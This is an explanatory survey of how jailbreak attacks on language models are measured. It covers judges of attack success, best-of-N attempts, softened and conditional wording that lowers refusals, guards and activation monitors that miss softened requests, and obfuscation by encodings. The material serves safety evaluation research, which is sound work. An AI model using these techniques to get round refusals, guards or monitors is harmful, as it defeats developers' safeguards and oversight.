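*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that repeated paraphrasing loses variety. Models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The versions settled into a two-step cycle, each resembling the one from two rounds before. On a scale where 1 means an exact repeat, English sentences scored between 0.60 and 0.86, depending on the model. The pattern persisted when the researchers alternated between models or instructions. The fifteenth version may therefore be little further from the original than the third, which makes the number of rewriting rounds a poor measure of edit strength.

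This makes some form of collapse plausible, but it doesn't test Wang and Huang's bound. Wang and colleagues followed a single chain of paraphrases by 2024 models and kept the most probable version at each step, which favours repetition. An attack that asks for more ambiguous wording may behave differently.

Wang and Huang try to counter collapse by switching to heavier edits as dispersion falls. But they report that dispersion settled faster with these schedules than without them, so it is hard to attribute the higher success rates to restored variety.

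As printed, the linear and quadratic schedules shift weight in opposite directions as dispersion falls. The linear schedule gives the heaviest edit level a weight of 1 − γ, where γ is the dispersion rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the weight rises as intended. The quadratic schedule gives that level a weight of γ², which falls. When γ is 0.2, the linear weights are 0.8 for the heaviest level and 0.2 for the lightest, while the quadratic weights are 0.04 and 0.64. The quadratic formula may be a misprint, since the accompanying text describes a shift from light to heavy edits. If the experiments used it as printed, two opposite schedules both reached 39.8% on GPT-4.1, and the order of light and heavy edits made no difference to the final result.

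## What counts as a successful attack

Edit strength and semantic drift describe the rewritten prompt. To test whether heavier rewrites work better, researchers also have to decide which of the model's answers count as successes. The criteria differ between papers, and the choice of criterion can affect the attack success rate more than the choice of attack does.

### Three conditions

An attack gives the attacker what they wanted only if the model doesn't refuse, its answer addresses the original request, and the answer is useful. An attack on the arithmetic model can fail any of these conditions:

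- **Refusal:** Asked about a hall with 17 rows of 24 seats, the model replies, "Halls vary a good deal, and the seating plan will give you the exact number." The reply is friendly but withholds the answer.
- **Wrong request:** Asked for a story about a cashier who multiplies 17 by 24, the model writes one in which she gets the sum right but never says what it is.
- **Useless answer:** The model understands the question about the hall, shows its working and arrives at 398.

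Suppose an attacker rewrites 100 arithmetic questions. The model responds to 90 without refusing, addresses the original question in 70 of those replies, and gets 50 right. Researchers could report a success rate of 90%, 70% or 50% for the same attack.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) divides replies more finely, into rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for how-to requests. The reply must be relevant, factually correct and complete enough to use, with its steps in a workable order. The paper accepts that looser definitions are sometimes appropriate, since answering a request the model should have refused violates the developer's policy even if the answer is wrong.

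A developer testing refusal training may therefore need to check only the first condition, while anyone estimating harm needs to check all three. Studies of rewriting should report each condition separately, because a heavier edit could reduce refusals while making the answers less relevant or less accurate.

### How judges decide

In this research, a judge is the program, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on defences, notes that the field still has no agreed standard for judging.

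The simplest judges search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count any reply without one as a success. Rewritten prompts easily cause errors in this test. A weak model that receives the arithmetic question in shifted letters may produce gibberish, which contains no refusal phrase. A refusal in French would also count as a success if the list contained only English phrases. The test may also count an answer as a refusal if it contains an apology, as in "I'm sorry your calculator broke. The answer is 408." *xJailbreak* (2025) calls it misleading to report this test alone as an attack success rate. Its own evaluation also requires a language model to confirm that the reply fulfils the request and that the rewrite kept the original intent.

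Classifiers learn from labelled examples to mark a reply as harmful or harmless. They can recognise harmful content without a list of phrases, but rewriting a prompt often changes the style of the reply too. If the attacker asks for a story, a classifier may miss useful facts in it, or mark it as harmful for its menacing tone when it contains none.

Graded rubrics give a general-purpose language model instructions for scoring each reply. The StrongREJECT rubric uses this formula:

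score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and any refusal gets a final score of 0. The judge separately rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, from 1 to 5. The evaluator converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the two, so ratings of 4 and 3 become 0.75 and 0.5, and the final score is 0.625. A convincing answer can still be wrong, so a detailed, confident calculation that ends in the wrong answer, 398, might score 1.

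Human annotators can compare the original request, the rewrite and the reply, and notice problems that no rubric covers. But *AlcaTRAz* notes that manual evaluations usually rely on one or very few annotators. Annotators without expert knowledge can also mistake a plausible answer for a correct one.

### StrongREJECT and inflated success claims

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) investigated why so many papers reported success rates near 100%. Yong and colleagues had reported 43% success against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies.

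They then compared automatic judges with five human annotators, who scored 1,361 replies from four older models to prompts altered by 17 jailbreak methods. The table shows results for five of the judges on a scale from 0 to 1. Bias is the judge's average score minus the human average. The rank correlation measures how closely a judge's ordering of the jailbreaks matched the human ordering, for GPT-3.5 Turbo only.

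| Judge | Bias | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 scoring harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Phrase matching overstated success by almost half the scale and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. The two best judges, the rubric and the HarmBench classifier, had almost no bias. Their average errors were low partly because some cases were easy to judge. On replies that people considered at least slightly harmful, the average error was 0.20 for the rubric and 0.24 for the classifier.

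Souly and colleagues next used the rubric to score 37 jailbreaks on 313 requests and three models. No jailbreak averaged more than 0.74 on any model, and most scored far lower, usually well below the figures in the papers that introduced them.

To explain the gap, the researchers separated a model's willingness to answer from its ability to answer well. They sent jailbreak prompts to Dolphin, a model without safety training, and applied the same jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o, so neither model had much reason to refuse. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals elsewhere tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's exam scores. A judge that checks only for refusals would therefore give high scores to some of the attacks that most degrade the answers.

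### How far to trust a judge

A later audit found that good average results can conceal serious errors on difficult replies. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies from four open-weight models. An automatic StrongREJECT judge had already flagged all of these replies as harmful, but the paper's counts show that people agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently because it swapped two percentages.)

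The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Many performed close to chance. For instance, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unaltered requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, since they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

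These figures probably exaggerate the error rate in an ordinary evaluation. The sample contained only replies that the first judge had scored as successful attacks, so it left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The annotators also rated compliance, not accuracy, and would have counted 398 as a success. The audit is still good evidence that a judge that is accurate on ordinary replies may be less accurate on the replies that decide a close comparison.

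Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of such errors:

expected measured rate = *T* × α + *F* × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, *T* is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and *F* is the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If *T* and *F* are 0.76 and 0.16 for the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The second model looks easier to attack only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

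If researchers estimate *T* and *F* from a sample that people have checked, they can reverse the formula:

α = (measured rate − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

Both measured rates then become 50%. The estimates have to come from the same attack and model, because the judge may make different errors on a story than on a cipher.

### Why the original request has to be the standard

A rewritten prompt may ask for something different from the original, and a judge that compares the reply only with the rewrite can't detect this drift. For example, if a faulty rewrite asks for 17 plus 24, the judge would accept 41 even though the original prompt asked for something else.

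*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* describes a request about physical assault that produced a reply about assault on the internet. Earlier judging methods would have counted this as a success because the reply was harmful. According to the paper's manual analysis, widely used methods based on GPT-4 overstated attack success by an average of 27%. The paper attributes this to increasingly elaborate jailbreaks, which add irrelevant material to replies and often pull them away from the original aim.

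Showing the judge the rewrite can also mislead it about the disguised request. It might classify the question about the hall as innocent event planning and mark "408 seats" as harmless.

However, using the original request can make a judge too strict. A judge with no information about the hall may treat "408 seats" as irrelevant, and a judge may be unable to read a reply in shifted letters. Evaluators should therefore decode or translate the reply first and tell the judge to ignore any story around the answer. *JailMeter* (2026) automates part of this work, using several language-model agents to remove material that the jailbreak introduced and extract the evidence relevant to the original question. The system was 97.27% accurate on the paper's own benchmark, but this doesn't establish how well it would handle new kinds of rewrite.

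### Measuring usefulness with known answers

The jailbreak tax study by Nikolić and colleagues measures usefulness without relying on a judge's expertise, since its harmless questions have known answers. Its five benchmarks draw on multiple-choice biology questions, grade-school problems and competition mathematics. To make models refuse these questions, the researchers gave Llama models extra training, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku maths problems that sounded dangerous, and used a system prompt with some models.

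The researchers tested eight attacks, only some of which rewrite the request. One countered the refusal instruction, another retrained the model, and a third filled the prompt with examples of compliance. Two used optimisation to find text that would prevent a refusal. The other three were MultiJail, which translates the question, and PAIR and TAP, which rewrite it automatically.

The study calculates capability loss relative to the original, unrestricted model:

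loss = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy

The paper formally defines a successful attack as one that gets any reply other than a refusal. It measures accuracy after the attack only on those replies, so a weak attack can still have a low loss. One passage gives a stricter rule for maths questions, under which an attack succeeds only if the answer is correct. The loss figures can't be based on that rule, because accuracy among successful attacks would then always be 100%.

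In one test, PAIR reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on grade-school math problems by 91%, close to the study's maximum of 92%. The unrestricted model solved 93.9% of these problems, so a loss of that size leaves an accuracy of about 8%. Directly countering the instruction to refuse restored the model's full accuracy, so that instruction had not damaged its mathematical ability.

How well an attack prevented refusals was a poor predictor of how good the answers were. In one test on biology questions, filling the prompt with examples worked less than 20% of the time, but largely preserved accuracy when it did work. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got past refusals in over 99% of cases, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. The comparison used versions of the same problems about unicorns, potions and other odd but harmless subjects, so the unfamiliar subject matter alone is unlikely to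 explain the drop.

Accuracy didn't consistently fall more on harder problems. PAIR reduced accuracy by over 80% on the hardest competition problems, but both PAIR and TAP lowered it most on grade-school problems. These results come from models that are now outdated, and Zhu and colleagues have since found that stronger models lose much less capability.

With rewriting attacks, some of the loss in accuracy may come from rewrites that changed the problem. Nikolić and colleagues told the attacking model in TAP, and in one version of PAIR, not to alter the question itself, but the model may still have changed it. To separate drift from poor reasoning, researchers would have to check the rewritten problems as well as the answers.

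### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.05, 20 attempts give a 64% chance.

This formula applies to a single request and can be badly wrong when researchers use the average probability for a whole collection. Suppose *p* is 0.10 for half the requests and zero for the other half, so the average is 0.05. After 20 attempts on each request, the attacker has succeeded on about 88% of the first half and none of the second, or 44% overall. More attempts can never raise the total above 50%. Using the average overstates the success of repeated attempts unless all requests are equally difficult.

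Real requests differ in difficulty. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models many randomly altered versions of 159 harmful requests and checked the apparent successes by hand. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, the success rate was 41% with 100 attempts per request and 78% with 10,000. A single attempt with the unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time. When they ranked requests by how many attempts each needed, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was 0.6 to 0.8, so requests that were hard to jailbreak on one model were usually hard on others.

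*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same data to show how a few difficult requests shape the overall curve. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across requests falls more slowly because the easy requests soon succeed and the remaining failures come mostly from requests with a tiny *p*.

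This matters when researchers estimate the effect of many attempts from a small test. If a request fails in all 100 attempts, its observed success rate is zero, and the formula predicts it will never succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how *p* varies across the whole collection of requests. From 100 attempts per request, this method predicted success rates after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Applying the formula to each request's observed rate gave an average error of 12.04 points.

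Which of two attacks is better can also depend on the number of attempts. Suppose one attack has a 20% chance of success on each attempt at any request, while another always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest. The second has the higher success rate with one attempt per request, 30% to 20%, but the first leads by 67% to 30% after five. Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal against GPT-4.1-mini, where an attack that did worse on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

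Attempts count separately only if they differ meaningfully. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that sent the same encoded prompt 100 times to a model set to give nearly identical replies, so the 100 attempts were hardly more informative than one. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct replies each request produced.

Judge errors also accumulate with repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed replies as successful, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success in 100 attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that made the most attempts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false successes.

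### What a success rate must state

Chouldechova and colleagues show that success rates can't establish which attack is better if one gets many more attempts than the other. Huang and colleagues had reported 89% success for their method against Llama 2, a 2023 model, and 31% for a rival. But their method took the best of 392 replies to each request, while the rival had only one. With 392 attempts, even a method with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

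For a success rate to be comparable with another, the researchers need to report:

- **The requests:** which collection they used, and how often the model answers the unaltered versions. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.
- **The target:** the exact model, its settings and any guard.
- **The definition of success:** which of the three conditions an answer had to meet, and how many answers failed each one.
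- **The judge:** what it saw, and its error rates for each attack and target model, measured against human labels.
- **The attempts:** how many each request received, how much they differed, and whether one success was enough.
- **The capability loss:** how the answers compare with those of an unrestricted model, where one is available.

For the arithmetic model, a usable report might read: "The model refused all 100 questions when we asked them plainly. When we tried up to 20 different rewrites of each question, we obtained correct answers to 44 of them, which we checked against an answer key. Before refusal training, the same model answered 98 of the original questions correctly."

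## Light edits: changes of wording

The lightest rewrites swap a word, soften a phrase or turn a command into a question. Most current models can still understand the request, so if a model refuses one version and answers another, the cause is probably the wording. Three studies from 2026 measured how much such edits affect refusal. In these studies, refusal depended much more on how openly a prompt stated its aim than on how much of its text had changed.

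### One request at three levels of explicitness

Karne compared three versions of 647 harmful requests from public collections. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it outright, sometimes adding that the act is illegal or whom it would hurt. For the arithmetic model, the three versions might be:

- Indirect: "How many people could sit in a hall with 17 rows of 24 seats?"
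- Direct: "What is 17 times 24?"
- Blunt: "I know you're not allowed to do arithmetic, but multiply 17 by 24 anyway."

Language models and people checked that the versions made the same request, as described in the section on semantic drift. Karne then sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from 2026, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the help requested. Karne also sent the same prompts to a second model, Qwen3-32B, and used four guards to classify them. Two of the guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, date from 2024 and are no longer current.

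| | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered by Gemma-4-31B | 52.6% | 11.0% | 1.9% |
| Answered by Qwen3-32B | 74.5% | 17.6% | 4.2% |
| Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Flagged by Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| Flagged by WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| Flagged by gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Gemma answered 340 requests in their indirect versions and only 12 in their blunt ones. This would be appropriate if the softer requests asked for something less harmful. Karne tested this with the 344 "flipped" requests, which Gemma refused all eight times when they were blunt but answered at least once in a softer version. Two automatic graders compared the answers with the original request, not with the softened wording. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

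Two people also read a sample of 200 answers beside the original requests, without knowing that the model might have seen different wording. One judged that 194 of the 200 gave the asker usable help, and the other judged that all 198 they rated did. This is strong evidence that the answers to the softer versions provided what the original requests asked for, although nobody tested whether the advice would work in practice.

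A blunt version can still give the model more reason for suspicion than an indirect one, for example if the user says they want to break the law. Some difference in how the model treats the two versions is reasonable if the developer wants refusals to depend on the user's apparent intentions, but not if the aim is to withhold dangerous information, since the answer is just as useful either way. The direct versions largely avoid this problem because Karne told the rewriter to leave out any stated malice or mention of illegality. Gemma still answered far fewer of them than of the indirect versions.

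The distinction between the direct and blunt versions is less clear. Two people ranked the three versions of 100 requests by how explicit they were. They ranked the indirect version as least explicit in 88% and 83% of cases, but put all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, usually because they thought the direct version was more explicit than the blunt one. The indirect versions could also use a hypothetical case, a third person or a harmless pretext, so some of their success may come from framing rather than softer words.

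### Guards miss the requests that the model answers

A guard adds protection only when it flags something the model would have answered. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts, then counted how many of the 344 flipped requests had a version that Gemma answered and the guard missed. The best guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 requests this way, and the worst, Llama Guard 3, missed 321.

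The guards were also better at catching requests that Gemma refused anyway. Among the indirect versions, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of those that Gemma refused but only 4% of those it answered. When Karne sorted the requests into eight categories of harm and pooled the four guards, they caught refused requests more often than answered ones in every category. Severity could still explain part of the gap, because Gemma may answer the less serious requests within a category, which a guard could reasonably let through.

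With a lower threshold, the guards catch more of the flipped requests but also flag more ordinary prompts. When they were allowed to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, they still missed more than a third of the flipped requests on average.

Developers often combine guards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two guards miss 50% and 60% of requests, and their errors are independent, only 30% of requests will get past both. Karne tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors (the four guards and three monitors that read Gemma's internal activity). In 15 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent.

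With each monitor at its usual threshold, the best pair reduced the number of missed requests from 153 to 108. Most of this improvement came from flagging more prompts. The pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, and at that false positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed 116 requests.

Karne held each pair of monitors to a total false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, flagging a prompt whenever either monitor flagged it never beat the best single guard. Averaging the two monitors' scores helped in only one of the 21 pairs, where it reduced the number of missed prompts to 133. All seven monitors together missed 184 at the same rate, more than the best guard alone.

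### Harm signals weaken as the wording softens

To find out why the model and the guards fail on the same requests, Karne measured a "harm reading" inside Gemma. The difference between the model's average internal activity on 100 harmful prompts and its average on 100 harmless ones defines a direction, and a new prompt's reading is how far its activity lies along that direction. Readings are given in standard deviations (SD) of the readings for ordinary prompts, and only 1% of ordinary prompts have a reading above 2.1.

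Requests that Gemma refused had average readings of 3.1 when indirect and 4.9 when blunt. Those it answered averaged between 1.2 and 1.5 at every level. For the flipped requests, the reading fell by an average of 3.8 SD between the blunt version and the softest one that Gemma answered. A monitor based on this reading is therefore likely to miss the requests that the model answers.

These readings show only that bluntness and the harm signal rise together. To test cause and effect, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's internal activity while it processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered, leaving the text the same. The change copied the average shift in activity from an indirect request to its blunt version. The guard flagged 26% of these requests before the change, 91% with half the average shift and 100% with the full shift. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

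Bluntness alone seems to account for most of this effect. When Karne calculated the shift from harmless prompts written at the same three levels, the full shift still raised the flag rate to 96%. Removing the part of the original shift that matched the guard's harm reading left the rate at 85%. This is good evidence that Qwen3Guard responds to bluntness as if it were harm. However, Karne tested only one guard in this way, and information about harm may remain elsewhere in the guard's internal activity.

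### Replacing a single word

A much smaller edit can also change the response. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) studied harmless prompts that sound dangerous and that models often refuse. A program picked the word that seemed to contribute most to each refusal, and a language model replaced it with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters answered each version ten times. The replacement reduced the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word in the same prompts changed the rate by at most 2 points.

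However, some of the replacements changed the request. Two language models that had not written the synonyms later checked the edited prompts. One judged that 61% still asked for the same thing, and the other judged that 79% did. For the prompts that both accepted, the refusal rate fell by 2 to 16 percentage points. Replacing a single word can therefore affect refusal without changing the request, but the effect is smaller than the main result suggests.

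The researchers also tried this with harmful prompts. In about a quarter of them, the key word had no synonym that kept the meaning without the harmful association. Where a replacement was possible, refusals fell by 8 to 23 points, or by 1 to 10 points for the prompts that both checkers accepted, but the share of harmful replies rose by at most 4 points. The study counted only explicit statements as refusals, so many apparent successes may not have given the attacker a useful answer.

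Adding a word can instead make models refuse more often. Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated word for something harmful to the end of 130 prompts that all eight models had sometimes answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. The models may have treated the word as part of the request, so the increase doesn't show that the word alone triggered refusals. In a related test on harmless prompts, one model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted in 98.6% of its refusals.

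### Changing the form of the sentence

Safety tests often use commands, such as "Multiply 17 by 24." In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, including questions in different tenses, passive questions, statements and conditionals. A conditional version of the arithmetic request would be "If someone multiplied 17 by 24, what would they get?" The researchers tried each version ten times on 16 models, many of them older models from 2024.

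The conditional was the most effective form for every model, raising the attack success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points over the plain command. Picking the best of seven forms after seeing the results can exaggerate an attack's strength, but that probably explains little of this increase, because the same form was best for every model. Larger models weren't consistently safer, and in three of the eight model families the larger model had the bigger increase.

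The classifier used to judge success detected harmful, compliant replies but didn't check whether each reply answered the original command. The researchers checked the meaning of the rewrites only by reading samples, so some of the increase could come from rewrites that changed the request.

Klerings and colleagues then found a feature inside Gemma-2 2B, a small, older model, that was more active for commands. When they strengthened this feature, the model refused every harmful non-command it had previously answered. Strengthening random features produced refusals in only about 18% of cases. The command feature can therefore cause the model to refuse harmful requests.

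Weakening the same feature had much less effect. The model stopped refusing 23% of 100 harmful commands it had previously refused, but only 8% led to harmful answers. The researchers conclude that a signal about the request's meaning can sustain a refusal even without the command form. In a separate test, three larger models refused at most 1% of 60 everyday commands, so the command form alone doesn't cause a refusal when a request is clearly harmless.

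The meaning signal also seemed to persist when the grammar changed. A simple classifier based on the models' internal activity separated harmful from harmless requests with about 70% accuracy, whether or not the requests were commands. That is a modest score, since guessing would give 50%.

This may be consistent with Karne's finding that harm readings drop as requests become less explicit. Karne measured the strength of the signal, while Klerings and colleagues tested whether it could separate two groups, which a weaker signal may still do. In Karne's study, the harm reading of an indirect harmful request was higher than that of an ordinary prompt about 83% of the time.

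Different rewrites may also affect different signals. *HARC* (2026) found that one role-play attack lowered a model's refusal signal but not its harm signal. Prompts from the automated method PAIR lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. Changing a command into a question may work more like the role-play attack, and softening the aim more like PAIR, but nobody has tested both edits on the same model with the same measurements.

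### Why soft wording might look safe

A common explanation for these results is that models learn surface cues along with the meaning of harmful requests. The argument has three steps:

1. The requests that a model learns to refuse are mostly worded bluntly.
2. The model therefore learns to treat bluntness as a sign of harm.
3. When a harmful request is worded softly, that sign is missing, so the model treats the request as safe.

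A simple calculation shows how the third step could follow from the second. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of refused and answered requests, and that blunt wording appears in 90% of the refused ones and 5% of the answered ones. A model that looked only at bluntness would estimate the chance that it should refuse as follows:

*P*(refuse | blunt) = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 95%

*P*(refuse | soft) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 10%

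Such a model would answer most softly worded requests, including harmful ones. Real models also use the meaning of a request, but surface cues may be easier to learn. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that safety training for reasoning models favours simple features, such as sensitive keywords. Once these features predict the correct response well enough, training does less to teach the model the harder distinction between harmful and harmless intent.

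Public test sets are biased towards blunt requests. Of the 647 requests that Karne collected, the rewriter classified 335 as blunt, 298 as direct and only 14 as indirect. Golchin and Wetter infer that the refused requests in developers' training data share this bias, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Klerings and colleagues did examine training data, but they looked at grammar, not explicitness. In three public collections used to train chat models, 59% to 87% of prompts ended in a command, depending on the collection and training stage. However, in two of these collections the safety examples had a more even mix of commands and questions than the rest. The researchers think the surplus of commands in the other data outweighs this, but the safety examples may still be less one-sided than the explanation assumes.

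Stronger evidence supports the second step, that models learn to associate the wording of refused examples with refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took requests from a safety training set and removed the harmful parts. In the arithmetic case, "Can you help me plan a hall and work out 17 times 24?" might become "Can you help me plan a hall?" A version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless remainders before safety training and 71.4% afterwards, even though the training also included harmless requests with ordinary answers.

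Xue and colleagues also reworded the remainders to resemble the training requests less and less, and the refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 70.6%, then 64.3%, then 45.4%. The last set also dropped some details, so wording may not explain the whole decline. Llama 3 is an older model, and the test measured unnecessary refusals rather than jailbreaks. Still, the test shows directly that safety training can make a model refuse because of harmless words that happened to appear in refused examples.

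Klerings and colleagues tested the same step by training three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, another historical model. They trained one without safety examples, one with safety examples worded as commands, and one with safety examples in varied grammatical forms. The table shows the attack success rate over ten attempts for four of the forms tested.

| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied forms |
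|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

Training on safety examples worded as commands stopped every attack that used a command, but barely affected attacks worded as conditionals. Examples in varied forms reduced the success of conditionals from 85% to 8%, which is strong evidence that the form of the training examples caused the weakness. They also made models more likely to answer plain commands, possibly because fewer of the safety examples were commands. Attacks worded as statements rarely succeeded after command-only training, so models can sometimes generalise to a new form. Klerings and colleagues suggest that statements, like commands, make a harmful aim explicit.

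In another model, OLMo-3, refusal appears to come mainly from training after the initial stage. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the internal direction associated with refusal before and after that later training and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155, whereas the directions that represent moral content had a similarity of about 0.76. This fits the idea that models learn their refusal cues in later training, but doesn't show that blunt wording is one of them.

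The third step, that a model treats soft wording as a sign of safety, rests mostly on Karne's results. As the wording softened, Gemma's harm readings fell and it answered more requests. Only the Qwen3Guard experiment showed that changing the signal for bluntness could change a decision. Qwen3Guard decides whether to flag a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the same change would affect whether a chat model answers.

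The softness of the wording may also not fully explain how models respond. Zhang and colleagues added 24 words they expected to reassure a model, including some that suggested educational or professional purposes, but no group of these words reduced refusals. Words that described a literary style reduced refusals of harmful prompts by an average of about 19 points. The researchers did not test whether any of these associations came from safety training.

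### Softer wording, not more editing

Light edits also help show whether changing more text makes an attack stronger. In Karne's study, the median length was 46 tokens for indirect versions, 20 for direct ones and 32 for blunt ones. Gemma answered fewer blunt requests than direct ones even though the blunt ones were typically longer, so longer prompts were not always more successful. The difference in explicitness between the indirect and direct versions was almost uncorrelated with how much of the text had changed.

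Some edits made attacks less successful. Gemma answered 60 of the 647 requests at least once in their original wording, but only 12 after nearly half were reworded so that all 647 were blunt. In the word study, replacing an unimportant word changed about as much text as replacing a sensitive one but had little effect. Edit strength alone can't explain these differences.

The size of an edit may still matter when explicitness stays the same. Karne's indirect versions were the longest and the most successful, so their length could have contributed to their success. To measure this effect, researchers would need to write equally explicit short and long versions of each request, check that both still called for the same answer, and compare how often the model gave it.

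## Heavy edits: encodings and hidden terms

Encodings and hidden terms can make a request unclear to the model, which light edits rarely do. If the test model decodes "Jung vf 17 gvzrf 24?" incorrectly, the attack fails, just as it would if the model refused.

### Why success might peak in the middle

Many researchers therefore expect these attacks to work best at moderate edit strength. If an attacker changes only a letter or two, the model still identifies the request and refuses. If the disguise is too heavy for the model to decode, it produces nonsense or answers a different question. Between these extremes, there may be disguises that the model can decode but that don't trigger a refusal.

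This middle range exists only if a model understands more than its safety training taught it to recognise. Wei and colleagues gave a reason to expect this when they described mismatched generalisation, a gap between a model's abilities and its safety training. Its early training includes codes, rare languages and odd spellings, while its safety training consists mostly of ordinary prose, so the model can learn to follow instructions in a code without learning to refuse harmful ones.

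Their tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both now outdated, show the pattern. They put 32 harmful requests into a standard computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, usually couldn't follow them, and 91% of its replies were neither refusals nor relevant answers. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful, relevant answers to 34% of the requests, compared with 3% when they were in plain words. It still struggled with a letter shift like the one in the arithmetic example, but the researchers suggested that a later model might manage it.

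*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* concludes that making models larger won't solve the problem of jailbreaks, because safety training must also cover each new ability. It calls for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### The interval model

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Babel*, express the argument as a formula. They give each rewrite an "obfuscation degree", *O*, which is simply its cosine drift from the original request. An attack can succeed only if:

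*a* < *O* < *b*

Below *a*, the model's safety mechanisms detect the request, and above *b*, the model can no longer interpret it. Both limits depend on the request and the target model.

An attacker who alters text at random can't choose the degree exactly. Wang and colleagues found that random variants of one request had degrees that roughly followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If its mean is μ and its standard deviation is σ, the chance that a variant falls inside the interval is:

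*p* = Φ((*b* − μ)/σ) − Φ((*a* − μ)/σ)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above the mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the interval runs from 0.35 to 0.45 and σ is 0.10:

| Mean obfuscation degree | Chance of landing in the interval |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 24% |
| 0.40 | 38% |
| 0.60 | 6% |

The chance is highest when the mean is in the middle of the interval. Most variants still fall outside it, because their degrees vary so much compared with its width.

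A developer can narrow the interval by raising *a*, so that the model recognises more disguised requests. If *a* reaches *b*, the model recognises every disguised request it can understand, and this class of attack stops working. Lowering *b* would also work, but it would make the model worse at reading unusual text, including harmless text.

The model's main weakness is how it measures the degree of a rewrite. Wang and colleagues calculate the degree with BERT, an older language model whose embeddings may bear little relation to how difficult a prompt is for the target model. The letter-shifted question would probably get a high degree even though a capable model can restore every letter, while "What is 17 plus 24?" would probably get a low one even though it is a different question from the original. The researchers accept that some rewrites inside the interval will fail for this reason,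 but argue that such exceptions matter little in large samples.

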